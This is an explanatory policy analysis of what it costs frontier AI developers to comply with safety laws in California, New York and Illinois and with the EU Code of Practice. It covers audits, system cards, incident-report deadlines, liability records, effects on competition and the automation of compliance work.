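The price of an Illinois audit is hard to predict because no kind of firm has all the necessary skills. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares six kinds of firm on their knowledge of AI, risk management and compliance reviews, their reputation and their ability to protect sensitive information. The four largest accounting firms score low on AI knowledge and high on everything else. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the most about frontier models but had never reviewed a company's compliance with its own framework. Consultants, law firms, security auditors and smaller AI audit firms also have gaps.

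A developer could hire both an accounting firm and an evaluator. This would fill the gaps, but the contracts would cost more to set up, and it could be unclear who was responsible for a mistake. An accounting firm that already uses subcontractors could reduce the extra cost by hiring the evaluator as one of them.

METR's study of Anthropic took about 140 working days, which would cost $336,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. That is more than the highest cost estimate for the time needed to comply with the RAISE bill. Studying three subjects in that depth would cost about $1 million. These figures are only a rough guide to the price of an Illinois audit, which needs less original research but covers more subjects, and so could cost more or less.

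Demand for auditors will also affect what they charge. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the competence and financial independence requirements to leave few qualified candidates at first, and its *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start looking for an auditor now. A developer that does so will probably get better terms than one that reaches $500 million in revenue in 2028 and has 90 days to hire an auditor.

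The federal bureau's figure of 5,000 hours is probably the best guide to the cost of answering officials, because its proposed rule consisted of quarterly reports and replies to follow-up questions within 30 days. Divided among five companies at $100 an hour, that is $100,000 each. A staff analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature in August 2025 estimated only the state's own costs. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year, including pay for eight staff, under a version of the bill that still required audits. This money was to come from California's general budget rather than from developers.

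### Why similar companies pay different amounts

A developer that already publishes a detailed system card has little more to write. In a letter quoted in a later analysis for the California Legislature, the sponsors of SB 53 likewise argued that the law required little beyond what large companies already did voluntarily.

There is some support for the sponsors' claim. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study by Oxford researchers, collects passages relevant to each safety measure in a draft of the Code. The passages come from the safety frameworks and system cards of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A relevant passage doesn't show that a company complies, and the researchers did not try to judge this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter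 far more demanding than existing industry practice. In its findings for the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate credits the major developers with publishing frameworks but finds that not all of them provide enough consistent information. The sponsors' claim is therefore more convincing for the state laws than for the Code, and for the best-documented developers than for the rest.

How clearly a company writes also affects the cost. *Third-party compliance reviews* gives examples of vague wording from three leading developers. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative". Anthropic said in a 2025 framework that it "may" consult outside experts before some decisions, and Google DeepMind said in one of its frameworks that it expected its security measures to change substantially. Wording like this is easy to write, but an auditor may have to spend many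 hours working out what the company promised. An auditor could more quickly check a commitment to consult experts whenever a model reaches a certain score, but the company could also break it more easily.

The state laws require a developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, so a developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to protect them. But it also can't withdraw the model or monitor everyone who uses it, so its tests before release have to anticipate more. In the EU, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the standard documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The state laws have no such exemption, and their definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so publishing the weights requires the same report as opening a chatbot to the public.

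A company can also have heavy duties without releasing anything. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to report regularly on the risks from using their own models internally. A developer whose unreleased agents write code and run experiments has many more situations to assess than one that uses only the models it sells, and it has to keep reassessing the risks as staff give the agents new tasks.

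Experienced staff may make the largest difference to what documentation costs a developer. Latham & Watkins recommends naming a senior person responsible for safety, writing down how staff should escalate an incident, and reviewing compliance internally before an auditor arrives. A large company may already have people who do similar work for privacy or security rules, but a newcomer has to hire such people from a small group of specialists that auditors, evaluators and governments also want.

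### Records as evidence in court

Good records could also save a company money. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that documenting precautions lets a developer show, if sued, that it took reasonable care. Their evidence comes mostly from other industries. In interviews about nuclear security, judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough governance records could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get.

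US courts can find a company negligent even if it did what everyone else in its industry did. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. The same comparison favours documentation. The state laws count damage of more than $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. For a developer that had to pay for such damage, spending $281,000 on documentation would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of the damage by 0.03 percentage points.

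But as *Third-party compliance reviews* points out, a document showing that a company knew about a danger and did nothing could also help prove negligence. Documentation therefore carries less legal risk for developers that act on what they find. The risk also gives staff a reason to keep their worries out of writing, which would make the records less useful to a supervisor.

### One system card for three states

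The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because they are closely aligned and developers will offer their models in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins also describes the laws as closely aligned, and expects companies that comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. The table compares the duties of large developers in the three states with those under the EU's Code for models with systemic risk.

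| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | Sent to the AI Office |
| Report with each new model | Published | Published | Published, with summaries in machine-readable form | Sent to the AI Office |
| Can a system card serve as the report? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must meet the Code's own requirements |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
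| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year | Company notifies the Commission of the model |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |

To satisfy all three states, a system card must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps the framework required. It must also include simple facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. The Illinois General Assembly wants the summaries in a machine-readable format so that claims about models are easier to verify. Providing them in that format should cost little once a developer has built a template, and officials elsewhere could use the same files to compare companies.

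The EU's model report needs more detail than a public system card, so a developer could write the report first and draw the card from it. Some material would still be useful in only one jurisdiction. For example, the EU's standard form covers training data and energy consumption, which the states' transparency reports don't cover.

Incident reports are also similar enough to share, but the deadlines differ. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that its model has caused an injury that counts as an incident in all three states. The New York and Illinois reports are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, while California's isn't due until Tuesday of the third week. Once staff have written the report for New York, California's extra time saves them almost no work, so the strictest deadline in effect applies to all three. Staff can send the same text to each state and correct it later, since New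 York and Illinois both expressly allow amended reports.

A company could save more if one government accepted compliance with another's rules. New York's office can accept equivalent federal rules for incident reports, and Illinois can do so for its whole Act. A clause in a separate Illinois bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol meet one of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the codes of practice section of the EU's AI Act. The Illinois Act that became law recognises only federal rules.

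### Do the rules protect large companies?

Critics of regulation often argue that fixed compliance costs help established companies, because a newcomer has less revenue to pay them with. The Future Society's figures illustrate this, although it used them to argue for stricter rules. In its table, the smallest model has about a thirtieth of the largest model's investment but more than half of the largest model's compliance cost.

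Evidence from other industries suggests that the concern is real. O'Keefe and Frazier cite research finding that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave the market. Some exits may be beneficial, since the small audit firms that stopped auditing listed US companies after 2002 were on average of lower quality than those that stayed. But a higher fixed cost discourages poorly funded newcomers who would build safe models as well as careless ones who would build dangerous models.

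The usual reply, that size thresholds exempt small companies, is mostly right in the US states. A frontier developer below the revenue limit has only a few duties, including publishing a short report, reporting incidents and avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The revenue test does more than the computing threshold to spare smaller developers. O'Keefe and Frazier note that computing keeps getting cheaper, so companies with less and less money will reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. This criticism applies more strongly in the EU, which has no revenue test and lets smaller companies shorten their reports but not their assessments.

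A threshold also makes costs rise suddenly. A developer whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million might have to spend $281,000 on paperwork and, in Illinois, perhaps $2 million on an audit, which together equal about 0.45% of its revenue. Because affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, a young developer could face the full duties early if a large company acquires control of it.

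Industry groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed SB 53, which is weak evidence against the idea that established companies saw the law as protection from competitors. The scarcity of specialists may give those companies a more serious advantage. Even a well-funded newcomer could find that the few people able to test its model or audit its framework already work for its competitors or have no time.

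### Letting AI do the compliance work

Compliance may become cheap enough for small companies if AI systems can do most of the paperwork and testing. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, agree that this is likely for many tasks. AI could test other models for flaws, run standard evaluations, watch for security incidents, draft transparency reports, follow changes in the law and correspond with regulators.

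Some costs and delays would remain. Guards have to protect a data centre in person, and some kinds of testing need people to think of attacks that a model might not. AI also cannot shorten a waiting period, such as a proposed six-month wait before a developer could publish its most advanced model's weights.

Automating paperwork alone would not save developers much. If AI did 90% of the 2,810 hours of work in the highest estimate for the RAISE bill, a developer would save about $253,000, or 0.05% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Automated testing could save more, because the cost of testing recurs with each release.

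O'Keefe and Frazier propose that legislators could write a rule now that takes effect only once automation has made compliance cheap. In their example, a law would restrict the export of models that greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, miss at most 1% of dangerous models, and wrongly flag at most 1% of safe ones.

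This would protect small companies from high costs, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the rule could take effect too late if dangerous abilities appear before the automated test does. The 1% limit would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 299 independent examples known to be dangerous, without a miss. Frontier developers train too few models to supply that many examples, and older or artificially altered models might not behave like new ones.

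*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) bases its case for automation on speed. It argues that even with unlimited money, people could not check future AI systems quickly enough, because the systems are becoming too large and change too often. It also cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system. The estimate predates the final Act and is of little use for frontier models, whose development costs are far higher. The argument about speed is more relevant to them, since a developer may change a model several times before an auditor finishes reading the documentation for the first version.

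Automation could also move work from the developer to the supervisor. If a language model can expand a 50-page report to 500 pages at almost no cost, an official who reads 30 pages an hour will need about 17 hours to read it instead of two. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators use AI as well, but the agents that read transcripts for METR made errors that its staff didn't notice for some time. Length limits and random checks of the original records would help officials more than a longer document.

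Regulators could reward companies that use approved compliance software, for example by inspecting them less often. A company that fed the software false information would have to lose this benefit. Such a scheme could also harm competition, because the developers of the most capable models could sell the best compliance tools, and a small company might then have to buy them from a larger rival. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might wait until several vendors offer suitable software before setting up the scheme.
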